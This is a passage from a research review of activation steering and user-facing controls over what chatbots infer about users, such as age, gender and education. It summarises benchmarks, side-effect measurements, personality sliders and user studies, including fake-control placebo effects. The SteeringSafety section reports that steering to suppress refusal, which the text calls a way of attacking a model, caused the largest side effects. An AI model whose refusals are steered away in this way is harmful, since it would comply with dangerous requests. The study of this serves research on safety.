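|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning that edits activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning that adds to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
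| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last row matters most for TalkTuner, which takes its steering vectors from the weights of linear probes. In AxBench, probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Counting words also scored 0.914 on detection, which fits Garg's warning about the wording floor. The steering score of 0.098 shows that a probe can detect something almost perfectly and still supply a nearly useless steering vector. It doesn't measure how well TalkTuner's pins work, because TalkTuner steers at ten layers and changes attributes that affect many ordinary answers, while AxBench steered at one layer and often toward narrow topics.

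Increasing the strength didn't improve the weaker methods enough. With every method, replies became less relevant to the instruction as the strength rose, and at the earlier layers even the concept began to fade when the strength was too high. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. A user wouldn't have the help of this tuning, and TalkTuner uses one strength for everything.

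Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter version, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two small models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up just because models get bigger.

### How later methods narrowed the gap

Some of the gap came from how AxBench chose its vectors. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and someone has to match them to concepts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only the features that had a clear effect on the model's output, and reported nearly three times the original steering score for sparse autoencoders on the larger Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to concepts using labelled posts from the Stack Exchange forums, and chose a separate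 strength for each feature. Their sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA but below prompting.

Methods that train the edit itself have scored higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) steers by mimicking what a prompt does to the activations, and claims the best AxBench results so far at one layer of each Gemma model. On the larger model, its top score was slightly higher than prompting's, at 1.120 compared with 1.075. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the same model and got 1.079, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

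On the smaller Gemma, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a "shift adapter", which as its name suggests learns an offset to add, and 0.914 for LoRA. Both scores are higher than the 0.70 to 0.73 for prompting in the original benchmark. But LoRA scored only about 0.64 in that benchmark on the same model. A different setup can evidently raise LoRA's score by more than 0.25, so small differences between papers are weak evidence of which method is better.

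By 2026, the best trained edits did about as well as prompting on this benchmark, but the simple vectors used in most user-model studies did worse. Holmov and colleagues also found that trained vectors did better than ordinary steering on inferences about users. A company that wanted dependable pins would probably have to train an edit for every value on its panel, which takes more work than reusing a probe's weights.

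AxBench doesn't show whether steering is reliable enough for users to change what an AI infers about them. It tests steering on topics that appear in a reply, but a user wants to change an assumption behind the reply, which may never appear in the text. The published scores are also averages, with no count of the prompts on which a method failed or backfired.

### Telling the model instead

If prompting works as well as the best steering, a sceptic can reasonably argue that users should just tell the model who they are. Weeber and colleagues found that such statements do affect the model's answers.

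AxBench is weaker support for this view than it looks, though, because its prompts were explicit instructions rather than casual remarks like "I'm a man". For each concept, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma always to include that concept, and these prompts averaged 93 tokens in the repeat test by *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Later cues can also override a stated fact, as they often did in Neplenbroek and colleagues' scripted conversations until the researchers added steering. Instructions to ignore demographics did better than ablation in some of Yan and colleagues' settings and worse in others.

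Prompting might still be more selective than steering, since a sentence about gender mentions nothing else. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this idea on models that play the part of a described user. They changed one attribute in the description, such as whether the user liked taking risks, and checked whether this changed the model's choices about something unrelated, such as the color of a phone case.

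They asked two kinds of question. One offered two phone cases that differed only in color, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The other offered two sales regions with the same expected sales, one variable and one stable. If control were selective, changing the user's attitude to risk would change the choice of region but not the choice of case. Both questions matter because a model that ignored the description would also pass the color question.

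Each test had three versions, depending on what the description included about color:

- Bare: nothing at all.
- Directional: a definite preference, such as for muted finishes.
- Neutral: an explicit statement that the user has no consistent preference.

To measure a shift, Ren and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the two options under the two attitudes to risk. If a risk-lover picks tangerine 70% of the time and a risk-avoider picks it 40% of the time, the shift is 0.30. They counted any shift above 0.15 as a failure. Neutrality required the split between the colors to stay the same when the attitude to risk changed, but the split could be uneven.

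When the description left color out, changing the attitude to risk changed color choices in all the models. That isn't really a fault, because nobody had asked the model to hold color fixed. The other two versions did ask, with very different results. The ranges below run from the best to the worst of five open models:

| What the description included about color (or another unrelated preference) | Failures in 477 constructed scenarios | Failures on 160 separately written questions |
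|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0–3.6% | almost none |
| No preference | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% |

Stating a preference therefore protected it almost completely, but stating that there was none often failed to keep the choice neutral. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. In the constructed scenarios, when both the bare and neutral versions failed, they moved the choice in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases, so the model's original association between risk and color had survived the instruction.

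The gap varied between models. When the colors were red and blue of equal saturation, so neither was bolder, two of the models hardly ever failed, while two others still failed on more than four-fifths of the questions.

Asking the models what they had understood didn't expose the problem, because they correctly reported that the user had no color preference even though the attitude to risk still influenced the color. In a simulated investment task, adding irrelevant color labels to the funds changed the measured effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points.

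The researchers traced most of the unwanted influence to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. When comparing the two colors, the model drew directly on the description of the user's attitude to risk. Blocking that access reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but it also weakened the description's effect on choices that did involve risk. Prompting therefore has a problem close to the entanglement that critics object to in steering, since even a specifically worded instruction can affect unrelated choices.

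These experiments concern the tastes and attitudes of characters that a model was playing, so we can't assume the same rates for a person who tells a chatbot his gender. They also don't show whether prompting or steering leaks more, since nobody ran both on the same questions. They do suggest that a man who wants menswear without a change in price range would do better to state his budget than to ask the model to assume nothing about it.

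Even that can have side effects. In some models, stating a preference for muted colors also made the simulated user less willing to take risks. In the worst case, changing the risk preference had only about three-quarters of its usual effect on the sales question. A person who would rather not reveal his income can only use the neutral instruction, which worked badly. Steering doesn't obviously solve this problem, because Neplenbroek and colleagues had similar trouble when they steered toward "no information".

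Steering and instructions can also be used together. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved how well models followed instructions, though some models wrote less coherently. A panel could reasonably do both by stating the pinned attribute plainly in the prompt and steering the model toward it.

### Predicting failures before use

Designers could be honest with users about an unreliable control by disabling it, if they knew which controls were unreliable. They can estimate this for whole attributes before anybody uses the panel, because both of Braun's predictors are calculated from the training activations alone. Results from one model may also help with another, since the sets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the predictors only rank attributes roughly, and neither comes with a threshold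 above which a control is safe.

Testing the control directly is more informative. If a pin works on 300 randomly chosen prompts without failing, the designer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts, because a control that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This conclusion applies only to prompts like those in the test, and Tan and colleagues' results are a good reason to include conversations that push toward the opposite inference.

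Predicting which individual prompts will fail is much harder. Braun compared vectors for the same behavior built from different styles of training prompt. Mostly the same sets of questions were easy to steer with each vector, often with correlations above 0.8. The correlations were far lower for individual questions, and in some pairs one vector tended to succeed where the other failed. A designer therefore can't draw up a general list of prompts to avoid, because a prompt that is difficult for one vector may be easy for another.

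The interface could instead check each prompt as it arrives. It could ask the model a hidden question about the pinned attribute, with and without steering, and warn the user if steering moved the answer the wrong way or hardly moved it. This would add some computation to every turn, and it would catch failures only in what the model states about the user, not in the advice it then gives. None of these studies tested this check.

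Without such a check, a designer who required steering to move the odds the right way on 99% of prompts would have had to disable all 36 of Braun's vectors, because each one moved the odds the wrong way on at least 3% of prompts.

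## Measurements of what else changes when a model is steered

Even when steering moves its target the right way, it may change the rest of the reply. Someone who pins "education" might get shorter answers or fewer examples, and would have no unsteered reply to compare them with. Most of the experiments above used only a few measures of side effects, or none. Two larger studies covered a much wider range, but both steered the assistant's own behavior, such as its thoroughness or its refusals, so they don't measure whether steering one user attribute changes another.

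### Measuring one side effect

Ong and colleagues listed 67 assistant behaviors, such as asking clarifying questions and writing tests for code. They built a steering vector for each behavior, used it to steer three open models, and had another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviors. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured behavior.

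Take the cell for the effect of steering thoroughness on empathy. To fill it in, the researchers did the following:

1. They found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent.
2. They steered at five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four replies at each, for each of 96 prompts.
3. The judge scored the empathy of every reply from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength and took its slope.
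5. They averaged the slopes and multiplied the result by the width of the range.

If w is the width of the range and β the slope for one prompt, the size of the side effect is

Δ = w × (average of β over the prompts)

Suppose there are only two prompts and the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04, a width of 0.08. Along the fitted lines, the empathy score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 on one prompt, a slope of 5, and from 2.0 to 2.08 on the other, a slope of 1. The average slope of 3 times the width gives a Δ of 0.24. Δ covers the whole range, from steering away from thoroughness to steering toward it, so a user who went from no steering to the maximum in one direction would see about half that change.

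Each row of the matrix takes 1,920 replies (20 for each of 96 prompts), and the whole matrix takes about 128,000 per model. The researchers counted a cell as a side effect if its average slope differed significantly from zero after a correction for thousands of tests. They left out the rows for behaviors that their vectors couldn't reliably change.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
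| Behaviors they could steer, of 67 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a side effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |

Most of these side effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, about twice the smallest change the experiment could detect. A few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clearer explanations of policies raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied a lot depending on which behavior was steered. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

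These measurements all depend on the AI judge. A second judge from a different company ranked a sample of the replies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The human evidence is weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. These ratings agreed with the judge's closely enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance on only four of the 15 behaviors. Initiative and example-giving, which feature in most of the largest side effects, were not among the four, so what the judge scores as "initiative" may not be quite what a person would mean by the word.

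### Fuller answers and terser ones

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It ranges from replies with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions to punchy replies that answer only what the user asked. Steering almost any behavior tended to push replies toward one end or the other.

A tendency by the judge to give longer replies higher scores would explain only part of this pattern. The behaviors that pushed hardest along it were also those that changed length the most, but a model of the side effects based on length alone explained only 11% to 19% of the variance, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. Overlapping definitions don't fully explain the pattern either, because in ordinary, unsteered replies the largest shared pattern among the 67 behaviors explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The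 behaviors evidently start to vary together under steering, even though they are fairly independent in normal use.

The pattern doesn't explain every side effect. After the researchers subtracted it, at least 80% of the side effects kept the same sign, and in nearly half of them the remainder was larger than the part they had subtracted.

How much a behavior changed depended more on which behavior it was than on which one the researchers steered. The behavior the judge measured alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the changes, while the steered behavior alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviors seem to shift no matter which one researchers steer, so designers would benefit from checking those first.

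The direction of a change is harder to predict. Among pairs in which each behavior affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, like thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty in the earlier example. Such pairs are one reason similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction and its effect on refusals. A low cosine is therefore no evidence that a new vector will leave refusals unchanged, though some practitioners use it as a check.

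### Forecasting a side effect without steering

The same paper contains the best reply to its own bad news, which is that designers can forecast many side effects in advance. As explained earlier, steering along v shifts the reading on u at a later layer by roughly a × u·(Jv), where J varies from prompt to prompt. Ong and colleagues replaced J with one fixed matrix, W, which they fitted to predict later activations from earlier ones. They also trained a probe r at the later layer to detect each behavior. For this they needed only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. The forecast is

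r·(Wv)

and a positive value means that steering along v should increase the behavior that r detects.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can give opposite signs. Suppose the directions for behaviors A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both layers, so their cosine is zero, and W turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 1) into (−0.2, 1). Steering toward A then produces a reading of 0.4 for B, so B should increase. Steering toward B produces a reading of −0.2 for A, so A should decrease.

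The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviors whose side effects they had held back. In the 10% of cases with the strongest predicted effects, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the behavior would rise or fall 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

That result is useful, but it is not a clear improvement on simple cosine similarity, which got 66% to 75% of the directions right on the same test. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance in any of the three models. The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking the side effects of a new steering vector, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The method also works for behaviors that have a probe but no working steering vector.

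A designer couldn't rely on the forecast to find every serious problem. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects, although it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62% to 69% of the largest effects, but the designer would have many more cases to check. Knowing which behaviors shift easily was a better way to find large effects, but the designer learns that by steering with many vectors and measuring the results.

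### Side effects on safety

Fewer examples in an answer may be a nuisance, but some side effects are dangerous. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that first appeared in 2025, measured how steering for one safety goal affected others. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 18 datasets covering nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias and explicit bias
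- hallucinations that contradict the supplied text, and those that invent outside facts
- social behavior, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes resisting common misconceptions
- normative judgment, meaning everyday morality and political views

They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using five methods.

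| Method | How it finds the direction | How it edits the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference between group averages | Ablation at every layer |
| ACE | Difference between group averages | Ablation, then a reset to the average for the negative examples |
| CAA | Difference between group averages on two-option questions | Addition at one layer |
| PCA | Direction in which the activations vary most | Addition at one layer |
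| LAT | Direction in which differences between random pairs vary most | Addition at several layers |

Siu and colleagues call their measure of side effects "entanglement", though it measures changes in behavior and not overlap between internal representations. For every dataset outside the target area, they take the score after steering minus the score before. They square these changes, average them and take the square root:

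entanglement = √( (1/n) × Σ (y′ − y)² )

Here y and y′ are a dataset's scores before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets. If steering lowers the scores on four datasets by 3 points each, entanglement is 3 points. If it lowers one score by 12 points and doesn't change the other three, entanglement is √(144/4), or 6 points. The measure gives extra weight to large changes. It also counts improvements as entanglement, because squaring removes the sign.

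These are the averages across models and methods, in percentage points, without the questions on political views:

| Area affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
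| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The model's reasoning hardly changed, even when its treatment of users changed a lot. A designer who checked only exam-style benchmarks would miss most of the damage, as with Yan and colleagues' ablations.

The averages hide large differences between models. When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucinations that contradict the supplied text, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, such shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. Vectors made by different methods can evidently work equally well on their target but have different side effects. In Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced invented facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them.

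The researchers classified 990 changes outside the target areas as harmful, beneficial or zero, leaving out political views because neither direction counts as harm. Just over half (515) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were exactly zero. But harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared measure, because they tended to be larger. If each change had equal weight in that total, the typical harmful change was nearly twice the size of the typical beneficial one.

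The 84.3% is partly due to including the suppression of refusals, which is a way of attacking a model and had the largest side effects. Steering against hallucination or bias did better, but harmful changes still made up between 52% and 93% of the measure in every area.

Many of the smaller changes may be noise, because each social-behavior dataset has only about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves the score by almost a point. The researchers also cut replies off after 64 tokens, so they could hardly have detected the shift between fuller and terser answers that dominated Ong and colleagues' results.

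### Steering only when it seems needed

The simplest way to limit side effects is to steer less often. In conditional steering, the system compares the activations for each prompt with a stored "condition vector" and steers only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. Siu and colleagues compared this with two setups that steer on every prompt. The standard one rejected any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts, and the other had no such filter.

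Removing the filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. For refusal, conditional steering kept the extra effectiveness with about as little entanglement as the standard setup. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added only a little entanglement. Conditional steering did poorly on bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, and the system steered when it shouldn't have. It also had serious side effects in Llama, where steering against contradictions of the supplied text still left the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral questions.

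A control panel could use the same idea by applying a gender pin to questions about clothes but not to questions about algebra. This would protect the algebra answers, but the vector would still have its usual side effects on the price range or level of detail in the clothing answers. The system would also have to recognize which requests depend on the user's gender. This is difficult because models can draw on demographic cues in requests that seem unrelated to demographics.

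### Sliders that allow for one another

Setting several attributes at once creates a further problem. If a designer trains each vector on unsteered activations, the second vector has to work on activations that the first has already shifted. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to fix this by training the vectors in sequence. They trained a probe for one personality trait on unsteered activations, then steered along its direction at random strengths and trained the next trait's probe on a mixture of steered and unsteered activations. They repeated this until they had probes for five traits. This training makes each new probe less sensitive to shifts from earlier steering, so its direction overlaps less with the earlier directions.

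This resembles the repair described earlier, in which a designer subtracts from one vector the part that lies along another, but sequential training uses the shift as it appears at the later layer, after the layers in between have processed it. That difference may matter a lot. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, which found that making the vectors perpendicular did not eliminate interference.

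Hoppe and colleagues tested the sliders mainly on Llama-3-8B, aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model wrote a short response to each of the 44 items in a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table also gives perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, and which rises as the text becomes less coherent.

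| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors barely changed the personality scores and badly damaged the text. Sequential training changed the scores much more and did much less damage, but perplexity still rose by 46% and a separate measure of text quality fell by 23%. When the researchers set the range for each slider, they allowed a rise of up to 50% and a fall of up to 25%, so three sliders together degraded the text nearly as much as they considered acceptable for one. They also warn that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits are active.

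It is harder to tell how selective the sliders are. Hoppe and colleagues report little interference between traits, but their table of scores covers only the three traits they meant to change. The method also protects only the traits in the sequence, which didn't include length, examples or refusals.

The comparison is a reason for caution about pinning several attributes at once on a panel like TalkTuner's. Chen and colleagues trained the probes for age, gender, education and class separately and tested one attribute at a time. Sequential training would be sensible to try, though nobody seems to have applied it to inferences about users.

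### When a strong push overrides a profile

Steering can also override what the prompt tells the model about a person. Developers sometimes test an AI assistant by having a language model play the user, but these simulated users tend to be unrealistically patient and cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried to correct this by steering. They had a model reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and averaged the differences in its activations to get a "user role" vector.

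Moderate steering along this vector made the simulated users more realistic in some respects, with shorter and more casual messages. Qwen 3.5 9B predicted that the user would give up early in 48% of dialogues without steering and in 67% at full strength. But the model got no better at predicting when users would leave. It picked the right turn 4.4% of the time without steering, 5.9% at medium strength and 4.4% at full strength, where it often predicted that they would leave after the first message.

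The researchers then had the model play struggling math students, sometimes with a profile describing how a particular student wrote and behaved. Steering made the students' writing more realistic, but it exaggerated the behavior the model had been told to show by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students. Jeong and colleagues report that steering can "override individual user profiles", though elsewhere they say only that it may obscure them. This is probably because steering applies the same push to every student, whatever the profile says, so a patient student and an impatient one both become more inclined to quit.

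In this experiment the model played the user, whereas a control panel changes how a model represents the user it is talking to. If the same effect occurs there, a strong pin could make the chatbot rely less on what a person has told it about himself. For example, if a retired engineer pins "some schooling" to get plainer medical advice, the chatbot might also stop taking his engineering background into account.

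### A user who sets only "education"

Suppose that a user pins "some schooling" because he wants less jargon, and the chatbot's answers become half as long. There are several possible reasons:

- The model has learned to give shorter answers to people with less education. In that case, typing "I left school at 14" would probably shorten them too.
- The steering vector contains some of the shift from fuller to terser answers, perhaps because the less educated users in the training conversations got shorter replies.
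- The push is so strong that it disrupts the model's usual way of writing.

A designer could start to separate these reasons by comparing the steered answers with the answers the user would get by stating his education, and with the answers from steering with a random vector of the same length. The comparison matters because only the first reason concerns what the model has learned about less educated people.

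Ong and colleagues' results make it plausible that a pin for less education would change how full the replies are, but they don't show in which direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92, and steering toward analogies raised the score for explaining simply to beginners by 0.89. Simple explanations may therefore go with fuller answers, so the pin could just as easily make replies longer as shorter.

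Shorter answers can do harm if they leave out a warning or a next step. The user would have trouble noticing the omission, because the panel would show only that his education had changed. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that asking for something specific, such as two worked examples in every answer, would work better than asking the chatbot to keep everything else the same.

None of these studies steered an inference about the user, so the rates they report may not apply to such inferences. The rates could be too high, because many of the 67 behaviors are ways of explaining more, and these are more likely to change together than inferences about gender and age are. They could also be too low, because the judges saw only the replies and would have missed a change in the model's inference about a user's income unless it affected what the model wrote.

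Testing this would take little work. TalkTuner's panel has twelve values, and adding a row to the matrix for each would require about 23,000 replies, less than a fifth of the number Ong and colleagues generated for each model. Extra columns for the model's answers to questions about the user's other attributes could measure leakage in the same experiment.

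## Studies of people using the controls, and the controls that products offer

A person using a control panel has much less evidence than the judges in these experiments, and has to decide from one answer at a time whether a setting worked. Chen and colleagues watched 19 people do this with TalkTuner. All had used chatbots before and had at least a college degree, and 16 were students or researchers, so they were probably quicker than most people to notice a chatbot behaving oddly.

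Each participant asked for help with three tasks: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They did one task in a plain chat window, one with a panel that only displayed the chatbot's inferences, and one with the full panel, which also had controls. The researchers randomized which task went with which interface. Participants thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires after using the plain window and the full panel, and answered interview questions at the end.

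### How often the panel was right

After six turns of conversation, the panel matched participants' own accounts of their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. (The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check it.) That is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were so alike. All of them had degrees, and probably all of them were between 18 and 64, which TalkTuner counts as "adult". A panel that ignored the conversation and always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have scored about 86%, since 11 of the 19 were women:

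(100% + 100% + 58%) / 3 = 86%

Such a panel would be useless for the general public, but the comparison shows that the 78% figure is weak evidence that TalkTuner can tell real users apart.

Averaged over all turns, the panel was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Its accuracy kept rising for men as they talked but improved little for women. Six women chatted for more than four turns, and the panel showed three of them as male. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written "I don't own any dresses". The panel also gave "some schooling" for the woman who asked about camping and the one who mentioned dresses, although both had degrees. Chen and colleagues warn that the gap between men and women may not be statistically significant in such a small sample. Still, the individual errors look like stereotyping, as one would expect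 from probes trained on role-played men and women.

### What people found when they changed a setting

Participants liked the controls. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged 6.00 for wanting to use the control buttons in the future and 6.11 for wanting to see the panel's information. Without being asked, five of them compared using the pins with writing prompts, and they preferred the pins because they were simpler.

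Nearly half the participants found biased answers by trying different settings. The man who had been offered dresses also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he moved his socioeconomic status toward "lower", the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after pinning "male". One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer didn't match who she was. Another participant noticed that changing education or socioeconomic status made the answer "much shorter".

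Chen and colleagues treat these cases as biases that the panel exposed. They may be, but these answers all came from a steered model, and steering alone can change the length and detail of a reply. The researchers would have needed to compare unsteered conversations to show that the chatbot gives women vaguer answers in ordinary use.

The shortened trip is a bad sign for the control whichever explanation is right, because a setting about the man's social class overrode his request for ten days. He could notice this by counting the days, but most such changes would be harder to spot.

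Five participants said they found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and one pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to select "lower" on the panel to get suitable advice.

### Feeling in control

In the TalkTuner questionnaire, participants reported whether the chatbot's responses "changed as I expected" after they used the controls. Their answers can't establish that the controls worked, because a participant who pins his gender as "male" and gets a new reply doesn't know what the model now infers about his gender, or whether its inference about his age changed too. If he expects a more masculine reply, he may see one in any new reply.

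Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied control settings for social media feeds in *The Illusion of Control* (2018). People were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, "whether they worked or not". They also often took responsibility when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. A TalkTuner user whose pin failed might likewise conclude that they had chosen the wrong setting.

The effect may be small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a similar experiment on 762 American adults. Some browsed a Twitter feed with no control, some had a working "popularity" slider, and some had a slider that put the posts in random order. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, far less than the earlier study had reported, and only among people who used it. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users gave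 the same result. But people may have stronger expectations of AI than of a feed. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which players felt more immersed in a game after being told, falsely, that an AI was adapting its difficulty.

TalkTuner's participants compared the full panel only with a plain chat window, so their ratings combine the effect of having a control with the effect of that control working. If people rated their sense of control at 4.0 without pins, 5.5 with fake pins and 6.0 with real ones, a study without the fake pins would report a gain of 2 points, even though only 0.5 came from the pins working. A convincing fake pin for a chatbot could add a random vector of the same length as the real pin's vector, so that the answer would still change.

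### Sliders for tastes

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded what people wanted before they started chatting, which let them compare how much control people felt with what they got. The 14 participants used four chatbots built on Gemma-2-9b. Three of the chatbots steered recommendations along a scale, such as budget to luxury for gifts or touristy to hipster for a trip to Paris. These scales concern a user's tastes rather than demographics, but the steering works the same way.

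For each chatbot, the table shows the correlation between the preference participants had stated beforehand and the preference expressed in the replies, and the correlation between the steering strength and the replies.

| How the chatbot set the steering strength | Stated preference and replies | Steering strength and replies | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, only the user's messages | 0.03 | – | – |
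| The user moved a slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 people |
| The user chose between pairs of sample answers beforehand | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 people |
| The chatbot adjusted it to the tone of the user's messages | 0.14 | 0.40 | 5 people |

The slider's position predicted the replies, and the replies matched people's stated preferences reasonably well. The chatbot that used sample answers matched preferences even better, but steering can't easily explain why, because the strength of the steering had almost no relationship to the replies. The sample answers placed one participant 75% of the way toward "budget", but he then kept asking for diamond studs and designer jewelry. His requests may well have determined the replies more than the steering did.

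People's sense of control didn't closely match any of this. On average, they felt about as much in control with the slider as with the unsteered chatbot. They felt more in control of whichever steered chatbot they liked best, "regardless of if it is actually true", as Bo and colleagues put it. Five people preferred the chatbot that adjusted itself, although it ended up steering in the right direction for only 57% of participants, compared with 86% for the slider.

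The researchers also report that people rated their favorite steered chatbot significantly higher than the unsteered one on every question. That comparison favors steering because the highest of three ratings will usually exceed a single rating, even if all the chatbots are equally good. Every participant also used the unsteered chatbot first.

The choice of model probably helped too. In earlier tests on five models, Gemma-2-9b was the only one in which stating a preference about cost significantly changed the steered replies, and the researchers chose it partly because it still responded to what users typed. With another model, a user who set the slider to "luxury" and then typed that he was on a budget might have seen little change in the replies.

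### What people want done with an inference

TalkTuner lets people replace one inference with another, but they might want to do other things with an inference too. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to do with inferences in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, using a program called the Reflective Layer. It reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, picks out the facts they mentioned, and uses a language model to infer things they never said. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the writer feels pressure to keep working while ill.

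Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves, 12 each except for one person who had 11. Participants chose six that stood out to them, and the program added the six it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. After rating them, participants sketched who should have access to which inferences and explained their reasons in an interview.

People were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Average comfort was 1.7 for these 23 inferences, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising.

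Some of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong. The program had treated details from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into a chat as facts about the participant, and had turned another's single request into a habit. Others were correct but private, such as one about legal records and gender identity. Participants wanted to do different things with them:

- correct or remove an inference that was wrong
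- keep an accurate inference but restrict who could use it
- let an inference expire when the task that produced it was over

A pin addresses only the first of these, and only while it stays on. It doesn't stop a company from passing an inference to others, which was participants' biggest worry. They rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 with the AI platform using an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on their behalf. They also relied on seeing the messages behind an inference to decide what to do about it, and a probe reading doesn't come with those messages.

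Monteiro and colleagues say that their program's inferences are not what ChatGPT represents about its users, so we can't judge from the study how accurate a panel would be. The average comfort may also be higher than it would be among the general public, since the participants were very familiar with AI and had agreed to let a research tool analyze their chat histories.

### What ChatGPT users can change

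The controls that companies offer mostly work on stored text. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page for its chatbot, describes these options as of October 2026, though not every account has all of them:

| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
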